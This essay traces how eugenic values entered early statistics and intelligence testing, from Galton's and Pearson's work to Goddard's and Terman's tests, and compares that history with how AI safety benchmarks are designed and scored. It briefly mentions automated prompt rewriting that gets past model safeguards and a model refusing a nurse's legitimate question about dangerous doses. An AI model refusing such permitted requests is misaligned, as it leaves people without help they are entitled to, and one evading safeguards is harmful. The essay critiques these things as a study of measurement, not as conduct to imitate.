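# How researchers' values entered early statistics, and what this means for measuring AI systems

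## Early statistics, eugenics and what it means for a measure to carry values

Modern statistics developed in Britain between about 1880 and 1935. The correlation coefficient, the standard deviation, the chi-square test and the randomised experiment all originated or took their standard form in those years. Several of the field's founders also promoted eugenics, which Francis Galton named in 1883 and which aimed to improve human populations by influencing who had children. Mental testing developed alongside statistics, partly in the same London college and with much of the same mathematics. Historians have disagreed since the 1970s about how much eugenics shaped statistics.

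A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers and governments judge AI systems largely by test scores, and somebody has to decide what each test is for, which questions go into it, how to mark the answers and what mark is good enough. Such a choice is value-laden when evidence and logic leave it open, and ethical, social or political priorities help to settle it. Value-laden choices can be good ones. For example, a city makes a value-laden choice, and quite possibly a good one, when it rates its buses by the longest wait rather than the average wait.

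### Five statisticians

Galton (1822–1911), a cousin of Charles Darwin, had private means and never held a university post. He worked out ways to measure how a trait varies across a population and how closely relatives resemble one another, and these methods grew into correlation and regression. In *Eugenics*, a talk to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) said that eugenics aimed to get "the useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation.

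Karl Pearson (1857–1936) chaired that meeting. He had trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and had been professor of applied mathematics at University College London (UCL) since 1884. He turned to statistics in the early 1890s. Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, credits this mainly to his friend Raphael Weldon, a zoologist who had thousands of crab measurements and no good way to analyse them. Pearson devised the standard deviation, then in 1900 the chi-square test, which checks whether observations differ from an expected pattern by more than chance would explain. He led the new field of biometrics, which at the time meant the statistical study of variation and inheritance in living things. He wrote bluntly about eugenics, calling in *The Grammar of Science* (Pearson, 1900) for "a check to the fertility of the inferior stocks".

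George Udny Yule (1871–1951) studied engineering at UCL, where Pearson offered him a job as a demonstrator in 1892. He later taught statistics at Cambridge. *Yule, George Udny*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists his contributions as including a coefficient of association, which measures how strongly two properties go together, and work on data recorded over time. Historians do not usually count him among the campaigners for eugenics, so he is a useful comparison with Pearson.

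Charles Spearman (1863–1945) left the army to study psychology in Leipzig. In 1904 he observed that children who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, a single statistical dimension that summarises why the scores rise and fall together. He joined UCL in 1907, and in 1912 he and the psychiatrist Bernard Hart looked forward to an official yearly measurement of every child's intelligence. They thought it at least conceivable to require a minimum score for the right to have children.

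Ronald Fisher (1890–1962) came a generation later. As statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station from 1919, he developed much of what students still learn in a first statistics course. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) credits him with the theory of significance testing, the analysis of variance (a way of dividing the variation in a set of results among its possible sources) and the case for assigning treatments at random. He was involved in eugenics throughout this work. As a student, he helped to found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) found that during the First World War the Eugenics Education Society, a campaigning body, paid him £100 a year for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote several important early papers in its offices. He later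 campaigned to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of people then classed as mentally deficient.

Bodmer and his co-authors, one of them Fisher's student, wrote after several institutions had removed Fisher's name from prizes and buildings. Critics read their article as a defence of him. Aylward and colleagues, who are mostly historians, are much less forgiving. The two accounts agree on most of the biographical facts but disagree about how to interpret them, including how central eugenics was to Fisher's science.

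### The laboratories at University College London

Pearson ran two laboratories. The Biometric Laboratory, which he set up in 1903 with money from the Drapers' Company, studied variation in animals, plants and people. The other began in 1904 as Galton's Eugenics Record Office. According to Archives Hub's *Galton Laboratory Records*, Pearson took it over in 1906, and it soon became the Francis Galton Laboratory for the Study of National Eugenics. Galton died in 1911 and left the residue of his estate to the University of London for a chair of eugenics, which he wanted Pearson to hold. Pearson's first act as Galton Professor was to combine the two laboratories into a Department of Applied Statistics.

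When Karl Pearson retired in 1933, the university separated statistics and eugenics again. His son Egon took charge of statistics, and Fisher got the Galton chair, in 1933 according to Aylward or 1934 according to the Archives Hub.

Magnello argues that before the merger Pearson kept the biometric and eugenics laboratories apart, with separate rooms, accounts, journals and methods, and that he took on the eugenics work reluctantly, as a favour to Galton. That is good evidence against treating everything from Pearson's department as eugenics. It is weaker evidence about his convictions, since he had already argued in *The Grammar of Science* for restricting births among "inferior" families, well before Galton had a laboratory to hand over. Cain, in *Farrall (1969) Examines History of Eugenics at UCL*, summarises the historian Lyndsay Farrall's finding that the Eugenics Education Society lobbied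 and drove the political movement, while the university researchers supplied little leadership.

### The normal curve and the correlation coefficient

Among a thousand men, most heights fall near the average, with fewer and fewer further away in either direction. A graph of the heights looks like a bell, and the normal curve describes that shape mathematically. Two numbers define the curve, the mean and the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around the mean. If the mean is 175 cm and the standard deviation is 7 cm, about 68% of the men are between 168 and 182 cm tall, and about 95% are between 161 and 189 cm.

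Galton thought all biological data had to follow the normal curve. Magnello describes a modified pantograph that Galton built to stretch or squeeze any figure until it did. Pearson disagreed. One of Weldon's sets of crab measurements from Naples had two humps, and Pearson wanted to describe that shape as it stood, because the humps might be evidence of a new species forming. In an 1893 lecture he asked his students whether one can always fit a normal curve to a set of data, and answered "not always". Anyone can check the distribution of crab measurements or heights with a ruler, but mental test scores have no such physical check, and their distribution depends partly on which questions the tester picked.

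Correlation relates two measurements. The coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to +1. It is +1 when the paired values lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Here are the heights of five invented pairs of fathers and sons, with a mean of 175 cm in each generation.

| Father (cm) | Son (cm) | Father's distance from mean | Son's distance from mean | Product |
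| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 165 | 170 | −10 | −5 | 50 |
| 170 | 180 | −5 | +5 | −25 |
| 175 | 165 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 180 | 175 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| 185 | 185 | +10 | +10 | 100 |

The products add up to 125. A pair adds to the total when father and son fall on the same side of the mean, and subtracts from it when they fall on opposite sides. Squaring each distance and adding the squares gives 250 for the fathers and 250 for the sons. Multiplying these two sums and taking the square root also gives 250. Dividing the total by this number removes the effect of the units, so *r* = 125 / 250 = 0.5. In these data, we would expect a father 10 cm above the mean to have a son about 5 cm above it.

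Pearson's figures for parents and children were close to this. In a 1909 lecture that Cain summarises in *Pearson (1909) The Problem of Practical Eugenics*, Pearson put the resemblance at 0.4 to 0.5, took it to demonstrate the overwhelming importance of heredity, and called for a selective birthrate. The coefficient alone cannot support that argument, because parents pass on homes, diets and schooling as well as genes, and an *r* of 0.5 does not show which of them produced the resemblance. Fisher, a supporter of eugenics, recognised this problem in someone else's study of pauper families in East London, which he criticised for having no control group and no data that could separate environment from heredity.

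### The ideal of value-free science

Pearson thought his results were independent of his values. He wrote in *The Grammar of Science* that the scientist must "strive at self-elimination in his judgments" and offer an argument that holds for every other mind as well as his own. In a 1907 lecture at Oxford, *On the Scope and Importance to the State of the Science of National Eugenics*, he likewise said that researchers studying human inheritance should keep their work free of party, creed and sentiment, establish the laws of inheritance, and only then ask whether those laws agreed with current morals.

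Philosophers now call this the value-free ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* separates cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from contextual values, which are moral, personal, social or political. Almost everyone accepts that scientists need cognitive values. The ideal is that scientists should keep contextual values out of their reasoning as far as they can. One argument for it is that observation cannot settle disagreements about values, so a finding that rests on them will persuade only people who already share them. The other argument is historical. Nazi Germany condemned relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison because his theories conflicted with the state's ideology.

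Values can act in four places, which follow a division the sociologist Max Weber made in 1917:

- the choice of topic
- the choice of method, including what data to collect, how to classify them and which formula to apply
- the judgement of whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a conclusion
- the use of the results

Few people dispute the first and the last; the disagreement is about method and judgement. Galton's will funded research on heredity rather than housing, and every funder makes similar choices. Douglas, a philosopher who criticises the value-free ideal, notes that "value-free" was only meant to cover the internal stages of science.

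Critics say that values cannot be kept out of those two. Some words scientists need, such as "dangerous", both describe and evaluate. Accepting a conclusion means risking a mistake, and how much risk is tolerable depends on who would suffer from it. Even sorting the data can involve this kind of choice. In Douglas's best-known case, experts disagreed about which tissue samples from rats exposed to dioxin were cancerous, and a cautious classification protected the public more than a relaxed one. Defenders of the ideal can grant much of this. They say that perfect neutrality may be out of reach, but that aiming for it is still the best protection against sponsors and ideologues.

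Galton's 1904 talk shows how hard it is to keep values out. He proposed to leave morals "as far as possible out of the discussion", because no two societies agree about good character. He then listed qualities that nearly everyone except "cranks" would look for in the best specimens of a class: health, energy, ability, manliness and courteous disposition. People might agree on health, but manliness and courtesy are the preferences of a Victorian gentleman, and calling dissenters cranks does not make those preferences biological facts. Pearson's phrase "inferior stocks" also carries a value judgment. He relied on the biologist August Weismann's theory that parents do not pass on what they acquire in life, which is a largely correct factual claim. But the theory does not establish which families are inferior, or whether their poverty was inherited in the first place.

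Not every number these men produced was suspect. One example comes from a disagreement between Fisher and Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist who also supported eugenics, about how fast sterilisation would reduce "feeble-mindedness". Both began by assuming that a single recessive gene caused it, so that only people with two copies were affected. If *q* is the share of all copies of the gene that are of the harmful type, then under random mating *q*² of people are affected. If none of them have children, *q* falls to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation. If 1% of people are affected at the start, *q* = 0.1. One generation later, *q* is 0.091 and 0.83% are affected, a fall of about 17%. It takes 22 generations for the share affected to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

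Punnett stressed how many generations it would take, and concluded that sterilisation would achieve very little. Fisher, in a 1924 article, stressed the 17%. He had scientific objections to the model as well: he doubted that one gene explained every case, and he pointed out that affected people often married each other, which would speed up the decline. The Eugenics Society printed and distributed thousands of copies of his article. The arithmetic is right for anyone who accepts the assumptions, whatever they think of sterilisation. Which of its outputs belongs on a pamphlet is another matter. (The assumptions were bad anyway. Later research showed that mental disability has many causes, and Punnett's starting frequency was far too high for a condition due to a single gene of this sort.)

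### What AI evaluations are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions or software bugs to fix. The scorer turns a model's response into a score. It consists of the judge (a person, a program or another AI model), the judge's instructions, the scale and the cut-off. A safety benchmark is meant to show how well a model avoids some kind of harm. A capability metric is a number meant to measure how much an AI system can do, and it often combines results from many tasks.

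Suppose a safety benchmark consists of 200 requests for help with serious crimes. A model refuses 150 of them, answers 20 in full, and gives 30 vague replies that would not help a criminal much. If only full answers count as failures, the model is 90% safe. If anything short of a refusal counts, it is 75% safe. The two scores describe the same behaviour and differ only because of the cut-off, which is a choice of method.

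In late 2026, three groups rely on such scores. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model, advertise a new release and decide what safeguards it needs. Outside evaluators, including companies, non-profits and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run their own tests, partly so that the public does not have to depend on developers' claims. Regulators need evidence of risk that they can compare across firms, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models.

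Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that no instrument measures an AI system's capability or risk directly. Evaluators infer them from indirect signs such as benchmark results, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. Perrier also argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. The paper is a short proposal for a theory and does not audit any particular benchmark, so it cannot show that a given score is misleading. It also identifies a problem that is worse for AI than it was for Pearson's measurements of fathers and sons. Developers keep retraining their systems, so two sound measurements of what looks like the same model may disagree because the model has changed in between.

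## Deciding what to measure and what to call it

Researchers can't observe intelligence or safety directly, so they measure something they can observe instead, such as exam marks or refusals. The property they want to measure is the construct, and what they measure in its place is the proxy. People usually call the proxy by the construct's name, which is convenient and often harmless. But "ability" and "safety" are also words of approval, and giving a number such a name can lead people to conclude more than the observations support. Galton is a good first example because he wrote down every step.

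### Galton's route from reputation to natural ability

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton wanted to show that people inherit mental ability much as they inherit their build. He had no tests of ability, so he used reputation, as recorded in biographical handbooks and obituaries, which he considered "a pretty accurate test of high ability". He compared adult life to a long examination in which the world awards marks for originality, energy, oratory and much else.

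Galton went through *Men of the Time*, a handbook of 2,500 celebrities, to decide how much reputation made a man "eminent". He estimated that about 850 of them were British men over fifty, and that 500 of these were well known to people familiar with literary and scientific society. The British Isles had about two million men over fifty, so the 500 came to 250 per million, or one man in 4,000. He also counted the obituaries in *The Times* for 1868 and got 238 per million. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Galton made both selections, and his standard was fame in circles like his own.

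Galton then needed to know how ability was distributed. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet had found that the normal curve, which astronomers used for errors of observation, also fitted measurements of human bodies. Galton reprinted Quetelet's figures for the chest sizes of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and the heights of 100,000 French conscripts, which fitted the curve closely. He argued that whatever held for height would hold for head size and brain weight, and then, "by a step on which no physiologist will hesitate", for mental capacity.

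Quetelet and Galton read opposite values into the same curve. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) explains that Quetelet treated the average man as the ideal and deviations from him as a kind of error. Galton called the average "mediocrity" and prized the upper tail.

Galton's direct evidence for a normal curve of ability was exam marks. He printed one set, from the December 1868 entrance exam for the military college at Sandhurst. The lower part of the bell was missing, which he explained by saying that weak candidates had stayed away or failed. Elsewhere in the chapter, to show how widely men differ, he printed the marks of 200 Cambridge mathematicians, which look nothing like a bell. Of the 200 men, 136 got fewer than 1,500 marks out of a possible 17,000, and the best got 7,634. These were selected students, so their marks do not refute him. But neither list could show whether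 ability follows a normal curve, because the shape of the distribution depends on how many marks examiners give for a hard problem. Galton noted that each Cambridge examiner used his own scale.

He assumed the curve, then divided men into grades separated by equal steps of ability. He labelled the grades above the average with capital letters and those below it with small letters.

| Grade | One man in | Galton's description |
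| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | mediocre, like most people at a provincial gathering |
| C | 16 | slightly abler than the foreman of an ordinary jury |
| D | 64 | winners of "the ordinary prizes of life" |
| F | 4,300 | the lowest of the superior grades |
| G | 79,000 | superior |
| f | 4,300 | "idiots and imbeciles" |

Grades F and above add up to 248 men per million, almost exactly Galton's figure for eminent men. He said openly that he had "contrived" the grades to produce this match, so it is not evidence of anything. Yet he told readers that the numbers in the table "depend on no uncertain hypothesis".

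Galton tried to check the bottom of the scale against an outside count, but he made a mistake. He reported that England and Wales had about 50,000 "idiots and imbeciles" among 20 million people, or 1 in 400. Eleven pages later, this had become 400 per million. He took off 30% for mild cases, got 280 per million, and found that this agreed closely with grade f. But 1 in 400 is 2,500 per million, and taking off 30% leaves 1,750, about seven times what the curve predicts for that grade. From the supposed match, he drew the "undeniable" conclusion that eminent men stand as far above the average as idiots stand below it. Pearson pointed out in *Life of Francis Galton* that this conclusion really comes from assuming a normal distribution, though he thought the assumption roughly right.

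Galton still had to show that reputation measured natural ability. He defined natural ability as the qualities that "urge and qualify a man to perform acts that lead to reputation". Under this definition, he wrote, it is almost a contradiction in terms to doubt that able men generally become eminent. This makes reputation an accurate proxy by definition, but it doesn't show that the qualities are inborn, which was the point of the book.

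Galton offered some evidence on whether family help explained eminence. Popes traditionally gave their nephews the sort of help that other eminent men gave their sons. If this help explained the sons' success, the nephews should have done as well, but Galton believed that they had not. This was a sensible early attempt to separate upbringing from inheritance, though he admitted that he had not researched the Italian families with any special care. He also conceded that a great landowner could become an eminent statesman without unusual gifts.

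In a preface to the 1892 edition of *Hereditary Genius*, Galton regretted the title and said it should have been *Hereditary Ability*. He had preferred "genius" because "ability" does not exclude the effects of education. But reputation, which he used as his measure, does not exclude them either, so his data could not support the title.

### Civic worth and the social classes of London

In 1901 Galton applied the same method to a whole city, in a lecture in memory of the biologist Thomas Huxley that he later reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (Galton, 1909). This time the construct was "civic worth", a blend of character, disposition, energy, intellect and physical power. He did not define it more closely, and at one point wrote "however that term may be defined". He assumed it roughly followed the normal curve, but acknowledged Pearson's demonstration that nobody should trust the curve blindly.

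Galton took his figures for a real population from Charles Booth, who had surveyed London and sorted its people into eight classes, mostly by how much they earned and how regularly. Galton thought these classes corresponded "not unfairly" to the ordinary idea of civic worth. He combined them into five groups and rounded the numbers.

| Booth's classes | Per 1,000 Londoners | After Galton's rounding |
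| --- | --- | --- |
| H: everyone above the lower middle class | 97 | 100 |
| F and G: well-paid workers, lower middle class | 200 | 200 |
| E: regular earnings of 22 to 30 shillings a week | 382 | 400 |
| C and D: irregular or low earnings | 227 | 200 |
| A and B: criminals, "loafers", the very poor | 94 | 100 |

The rounding made the table symmetrical. Galton's normal curve had six groups, of 89, 161, 250, 250, 161 and 89 people per thousand, but the table had five. He therefore cut class E in half, then moved 50 people into the upper half from the group above and 50 into the lower half from the group below. That gave 100, 150, 250, 250, 150 and 100, and he concluded that civic worth was distributed "in fair approximation to the normal law".

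This test could not have failed, because Booth's classes rank Londoners but don't measure how far apart the classes are in civic worth. Anyone can line up a thousand people in any order, even by surname, and divide the line after the 89th person, the 250th, the 500th and so on. To test the curve, Galton would have needed a way to measure civic worth in units, as a ruler measures height, and he had none.

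Yet he still used the result. He called the lowest groups "undesirables" and skilled and unskilled workers on a regular wage the "mediocre class". Citing the statistician William Farr's estimate that an Essex labourer's newborn baby was worth £5, he reckoned that a baby destined for the highest class would be worth thousands. Booth's classes mainly recorded what the London labour market paid people, so a docker hired by the day belonged near the bottom whatever his character. Once the scale was called "civic worth", his low and irregular pay counted as a defect in him that his children would inherit.

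### Binet's test and Goddard's label

Galton also looked for a more direct measure of intelligence. According to Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*, he believed that intelligence depended on keen senses, so people who could tell very similar sensations apart would also be highly intelligent. In France, the psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon developed the first widely used intelligence test, which had a narrower purpose. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, wrote that they wanted to find out whether a child "brought to us" was "normal or retarded", and should therefore study the child's condition at the time. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which compares intelligence tests with AI benchmarks, describes the practical aim as picking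 out pupils with learning difficulties so that institutions could separate them from the rest.

Binet also made ambitious claims. In passages reprinted in New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*, he claimed to be testing "natural intelligence" and named judgment, or good sense, as the faculty that matters most in practical life. The term "good sense" expresses praise as well as description. Still, his test served an immediate decision about what to do with a particular child.

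Henry Goddard, who directed research at the Vineland Training School for the feeble-minded in New Jersey, put the test to a different use. His laboratory published the English translation, Binet and Simon (1916), *The Development of Intelligence in Children*. An account from Arizona State University says that Binet and Simon had used "idiot" for people with a mental age of two or less and "imbecile" for those with a mental age of three to seven. Goddard added a category for mental ages of eight to twelve. He called these people "morons", from the Greek for foolish, and considered them the most dangerous group. The Eugenics Archive notes that the category was vague and left diagnosticians much leeway about whom to put in it.

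In 1914 Goddard published the family histories of more than 300 Vineland children. According to the Gardner Museum's *Henry Herbert Goddard*, he concluded that low intelligence was probably a single inherited trait and that it lay behind crime, poverty, truancy, prostitution and alcoholism. He suggested sterilisation or permanent confinement as remedies. Punnett and Fisher also started from the assumption of a single trait in their argument about how fast sterilisation would work.

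A mental age of nine means that someone answered about as many questions as a typical nine-year-old. Poor schooling, deafness or an unfamiliar language could each produce that result. Goddard's label added a cause, a prediction that the person would never improve, and a warning to everyone else. He based these on family histories, not on the test, and family histories could not separate upbringing from heredity any more than Pearson's correlations could. His most famous history was a 1912 book about a family he called Kallikak, a pseudonym made from the Greek words for good and bad. By 1940, according to the University of Oregon's *"Feeble-Minded" Children*, critics had thoroughly discredited the book.

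### Can a technical definition remove the values?

The word "intelligent", like "dangerous", both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such an idea a thick concept. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that values therefore help decide what an intelligence test measures. People have countless abilities, from remembering a string of digits to calming a frightened child. Nothing in the abilities themselves marks some of them as intelligence, so psychologists choose the ones that they, or the schools and employers who use the tests, think important.

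Anderson's argument needs more support than the fact that experts disagree about what intelligence is. Chemists have disagreed about what counts as an acid, and nobody attributes that to their ethical views. Intelligence is different because being called intelligent is praise and sometimes helps a person get into a better school, so each definition favours different people.

The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian say a common way around this problem is to replace the everyday word with a technical one. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham, who propose that intelligence researchers study only *g*, Spearman's general factor, because its boundaries are a matter of "statistical observation". An AI developer could likewise define a benchmark score as only the share of the benchmark's tasks that the model got right.

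There are good reasons to think this. Anyone who accepts the tasks and the formula will calculate the same number, as with Punnett and Fisher's arithmetic. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that researchers who have made the background choices should then judge results only by standards such as accuracy.

The two authors first object that *g* covers only what all the tests have in common, while psychologists also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how many there are and what to call them. This is true but does not weaken Warne and Burningham's work much, since they meant to study less than the ordinary word "intelligence" covers. A better objection is that psychologists show *g* is worth measuring by pointing to its correlation with school results, health and jobs, which they chose because people care about them. A defender could answer that this is only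 a choice of topic, and almost everyone lets values guide that choice.

I think the reply succeeds or fails on whether people stick to the technical meaning afterwards.

One way to check a measure's name is to replace it with its definition and see whether the conclusion still follows. "Men in biographical handbooks often have relatives in biographical handbooks" is true, but it does not establish who should have children. "People whom employers hire by the day are undesirable" needs an argument, and Galton gave none. Binet's use of his test does much better. If a nine-year-old can answer only what most six-year-olds can, ordinary lessons for nine-year-olds will probably be too hard, and this conclusion follows without the word "intelligence".

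Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of task, show how hard it is to keep a definition purely technical. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines several. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) was meant to provide a common language for comparing models, but it excluded physical tasks without explaining why, and it rejected definitions based on economic value alone because people value other things too. OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Unpaid care for a relative hardly counts under OpenAI's definition but could count under the one in *Levels of AGI*. If a company met either definition and announced AGI, most of the public would understand "intelligence" in its everyday sense.

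### What safety benchmarks count as safety

Safety is also a thick concept. Calling a model safe describes how it behaves and suggests that it is all right to use. A safety benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its score supports claims about the construct it is named after.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They defined AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, so they included tests of bias, privacy and toxic language. They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" plus words such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy", then read the abstracts to exclude irrelevant papers. Two of the five authors first coded ten items separately and compared their answers. All five then divided up the benchmarks, a second author checked each assignment, and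 they settled disagreements by discussion.

| What Yu and colleagues found | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Uses pass/fail rates as the main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Tests only single exchanges with the model | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| States its own blind spots | 72 | 34% |
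| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled justification for those levels | 14 | 7% |

These percentages are rough. The authors stopped adding benchmarks when new batches revealed no new kinds of practice. That is a reasonable way to find out what problems exist, but it does not produce a random sample, and the authors call their counts indicative. A gap as wide as 166 against 36 would probably still appear in a different sample, but a gap of a few points might not.

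The 81% is also partly due to the nature of benchmarks, since a fixed set of test items has to come from risks that somebody has already thought of. Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 searched for new versions of familiar risks, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past a model's safeguards. Five brought in problems that researchers knew about from elsewhere but seldom tested as safety problems. Only two looked for dangers that nobody had foreseen. Testing known risks is useful, and a developer who skipped it would be negligent. But when a model resists 500 known trick prompts, calling the result "safety" adds a claim about prompts that nobody has written yet and, if the test used single questions, about long conversations.

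Pass/fail scoring involves a second, less visible value judgement, that all failures are equally severe. If two models each fail 10 of 200 tests, both score 95%, even if one produces ten crude insults and the other produces ten workable recipes for a poison. Counting those failures equally is a bad judgement, though the designer may think that leaving out severity avoids making one. Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about HarmBench, a well-known test of harmful requests, because it reports a single success rate for attacks across very different categories of harm.

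The problem remains when benchmarks grade severity, because someone has to choose the grades. In 22 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm, the designers relied on their own judgement, had a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason. To show a better approach, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about teenagers' mental health. They asked experts to convert the four levels of a clinical scale into weights, which came out as 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A failure at the top level therefore counts as much as ten failures at the second-lowest. Other experts might have equated it with five or fifty, but readers can see the weights, ask where they came from and recalculate the result with different ones.

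*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a broader review of 445 language model benchmark articles, in which Bean and colleagues (2025) found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In the rest, a reader could not easily tell whether one model was better than another or had been lucky with the questions. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. The two reviews used different samples and criteria, but together they suggest that designers are more willing to acknowledge uncertainty in words than to quantify it. Quantifying it would still only account for chance in the selection of questions. A precise refusal rate can be a poor measure of safety, just as Galton could have counted the entries in his handbook perfectly without learning anything more about inborn ability.

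### Whose harms a usage policy lists

A designer can take a list of harm categories from a developer's usage policy, the rules that an AI company sets for its customers. There are decent reasons to do so. Developers see how people try to misuse their models, and the policies are public and overlap a good deal with criminal law. A designer can also base severity levels on a policy. Yu and colleagues accept usage policies as a principled basis for these levels, along with earlier research and industry standards. But only 14 benchmarks had any principled basis, so very few can have taken their severity levels from a policy.

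But a company writes its usage policy to control what customers do, with its own legal and commercial risks in mind, so the list will tend to cover harms that customers cause on purpose. If a model confidently tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent has broken no rule. If a model refuses to tell a nurse which dose is dangerous, a test that rewards refusals may count that as a success. Copyright owners can sue a developer, which gives it a strong reason to put their losses on the list. People who get slightly worse advice because they write in an uncommon dialect may never find out, and they have no similar way to put pressure on the developer.

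Galton similarly let "leaders of opinion" decide who ranked highest, and he accepted their rankings as a measure of natural ability. A usage policy is a better starting point because anyone can read it and argue with it. Reporting that a model "followed the company's policy in 96% of tests" is useful to the company and its customers, but calling the model "96% safe" requires a further argument that the policy covers the harms that matter to everyone the model affects.

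Replacing the company with a panel of the public would not produce a neutral list either. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that demographic groups systematically disagree about how harmful the same scenario is, and they want designers to treat this disagreement as information instead of noise. Suppose that one group rates a reply 1 out of 5 for harm and an equally large group rates it 5. The average is 3, a rating neither group gave. A designer who publishes only the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, to give each group's view half the weight. Publishing both ratings would let readers see who would bear the harm.

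## Choosing the test questions and the people who set the norm

A mental age of nine compares one child with a group of nine-year-olds, so a tester has to choose the nine-year-olds as well as the questions. Psychologists call the people whose results set the average the norm group. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, made both choices for the Stanford-Binet, his 1916 American revision of Binet's test. *Time* reported in 1937 that about 250,000 people in the United States had taken it the year before. Terman was a eugenicist. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Lewis Madison Terman (1877–1956)*, he promoted the idea that intelligence was fixed and inherited, and supported efforts to control who had children.

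### How Terman standardised his test

To standardise a test, researchers try it out on a norm group and use the results to settle its questions, marking and average. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale* describes five years of work in which Terman, Lyman and colleagues examined 1,700 normal children, 200 "defective and superior" children and more than 400 adults. Most of the scale is based on about 1,000 of the children.

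1. He collected trial items. He started with Binet's tasks, such as copying a diamond or repeating a string of digits, and added 40 more.
2. He chose the norm group. His team went to schools in communities of average social status and tested every child within two months of a birthday. He then left out the foreign-born children.
3. He dropped weak items. He divided the children of each age into those with low, middling and high scores on the whole scale. If the high scorers did not pass an item much more often than the low scorers, he rejected it.
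4. He fixed the average. If typical eight-year-olds came out above or below a mental age of eight, he moved items to a different year or changed the marking until they came out at eight. This took three rounds.

The final scale had 90 items, including six for each year from three to ten, each worth two months. An eight-year-old who passed every item up to Year 7, four from Year 8 and two from Year 9 had a mental age of seven years plus eight months plus four months, or eight years. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the mental age divided by the actual age and multiplied by 100, so this child's IQ was 100.

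Terman moved the items until the average was 100, so the average is not evidence of how intelligent the children were. But where the items were placed greatly affected individual results. Terman calculated that on earlier versions of the scale, which were too easy for young children and too hard for older ones, the same borderline child would have an IQ of about 90 at age five, 75 at nine and 65 at fourteen. He also found that, of 104 adults with mental ages between 12 and 14 on his own scale, half scored below 12 on Goddard's version, low enough for Goddard to call them morons.

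The third step does not show that an item measures intelligence. Terman wrote that once an item agreed with the rest of the scale, it became "immune to theoretical criticisms", but agreement shows only that the items have something in common, which could be schooling or fluency in English as easily as intelligence. Terman also compared the IQs with outside evidence. They agreed fairly well with teachers' marks for schoolwork and with the children's progress through the grades, and they correlated at 0.48 with teachers' ratings of intelligence. Where teachers seriously disagreed with the test, he said they tended to forget that a child who had been held back was older than the rest of the class. Where a child's grade did not fit the test, he blamed schools for promoting children by age. Both explanations are plausible, but together they left very little evidence that could have counted against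 the test.

### Which group differences Terman kept

Terman reported a difference between the sexes on his 1916 test, as well as differences between classes and races. Boys did better at arithmetical reasoning and making change, and girls did better at finding rhymes and tying a bow. He does not describe dropping any item because of a sex difference, though he explained the sex differences differently from those between classes and races. Critics are therefore wrong about the 1916 test when they accuse him, as they sometimes do, of choosing items to make the sexes equal while leaving in class and race differences.

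| Difference | What Terman reported in 1916 | How he explained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | Girls 2 to 3 IQ points ahead at most ages | Probably real, but negligible in practice |
| Social class | "Superior" class 7 points above the average class, "inferior" class 7 points below | Mostly "original endowment" |
| Race | No averages, only case studies and impressions | "Racial, or at least inherent in the family stocks" |

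If girls were as intelligent as boys, Terman had to explain why so few women were eminent. He suggested that the professions had barely begun to admit women, that many women left work to bring up children, and that girls' upbringing discouraged ambition. He also thought that women's emotional traits might contribute. The three social explanations are good ones, and similar ones could also explain why a labourer's son who had to leave school at twelve did not become eminent.

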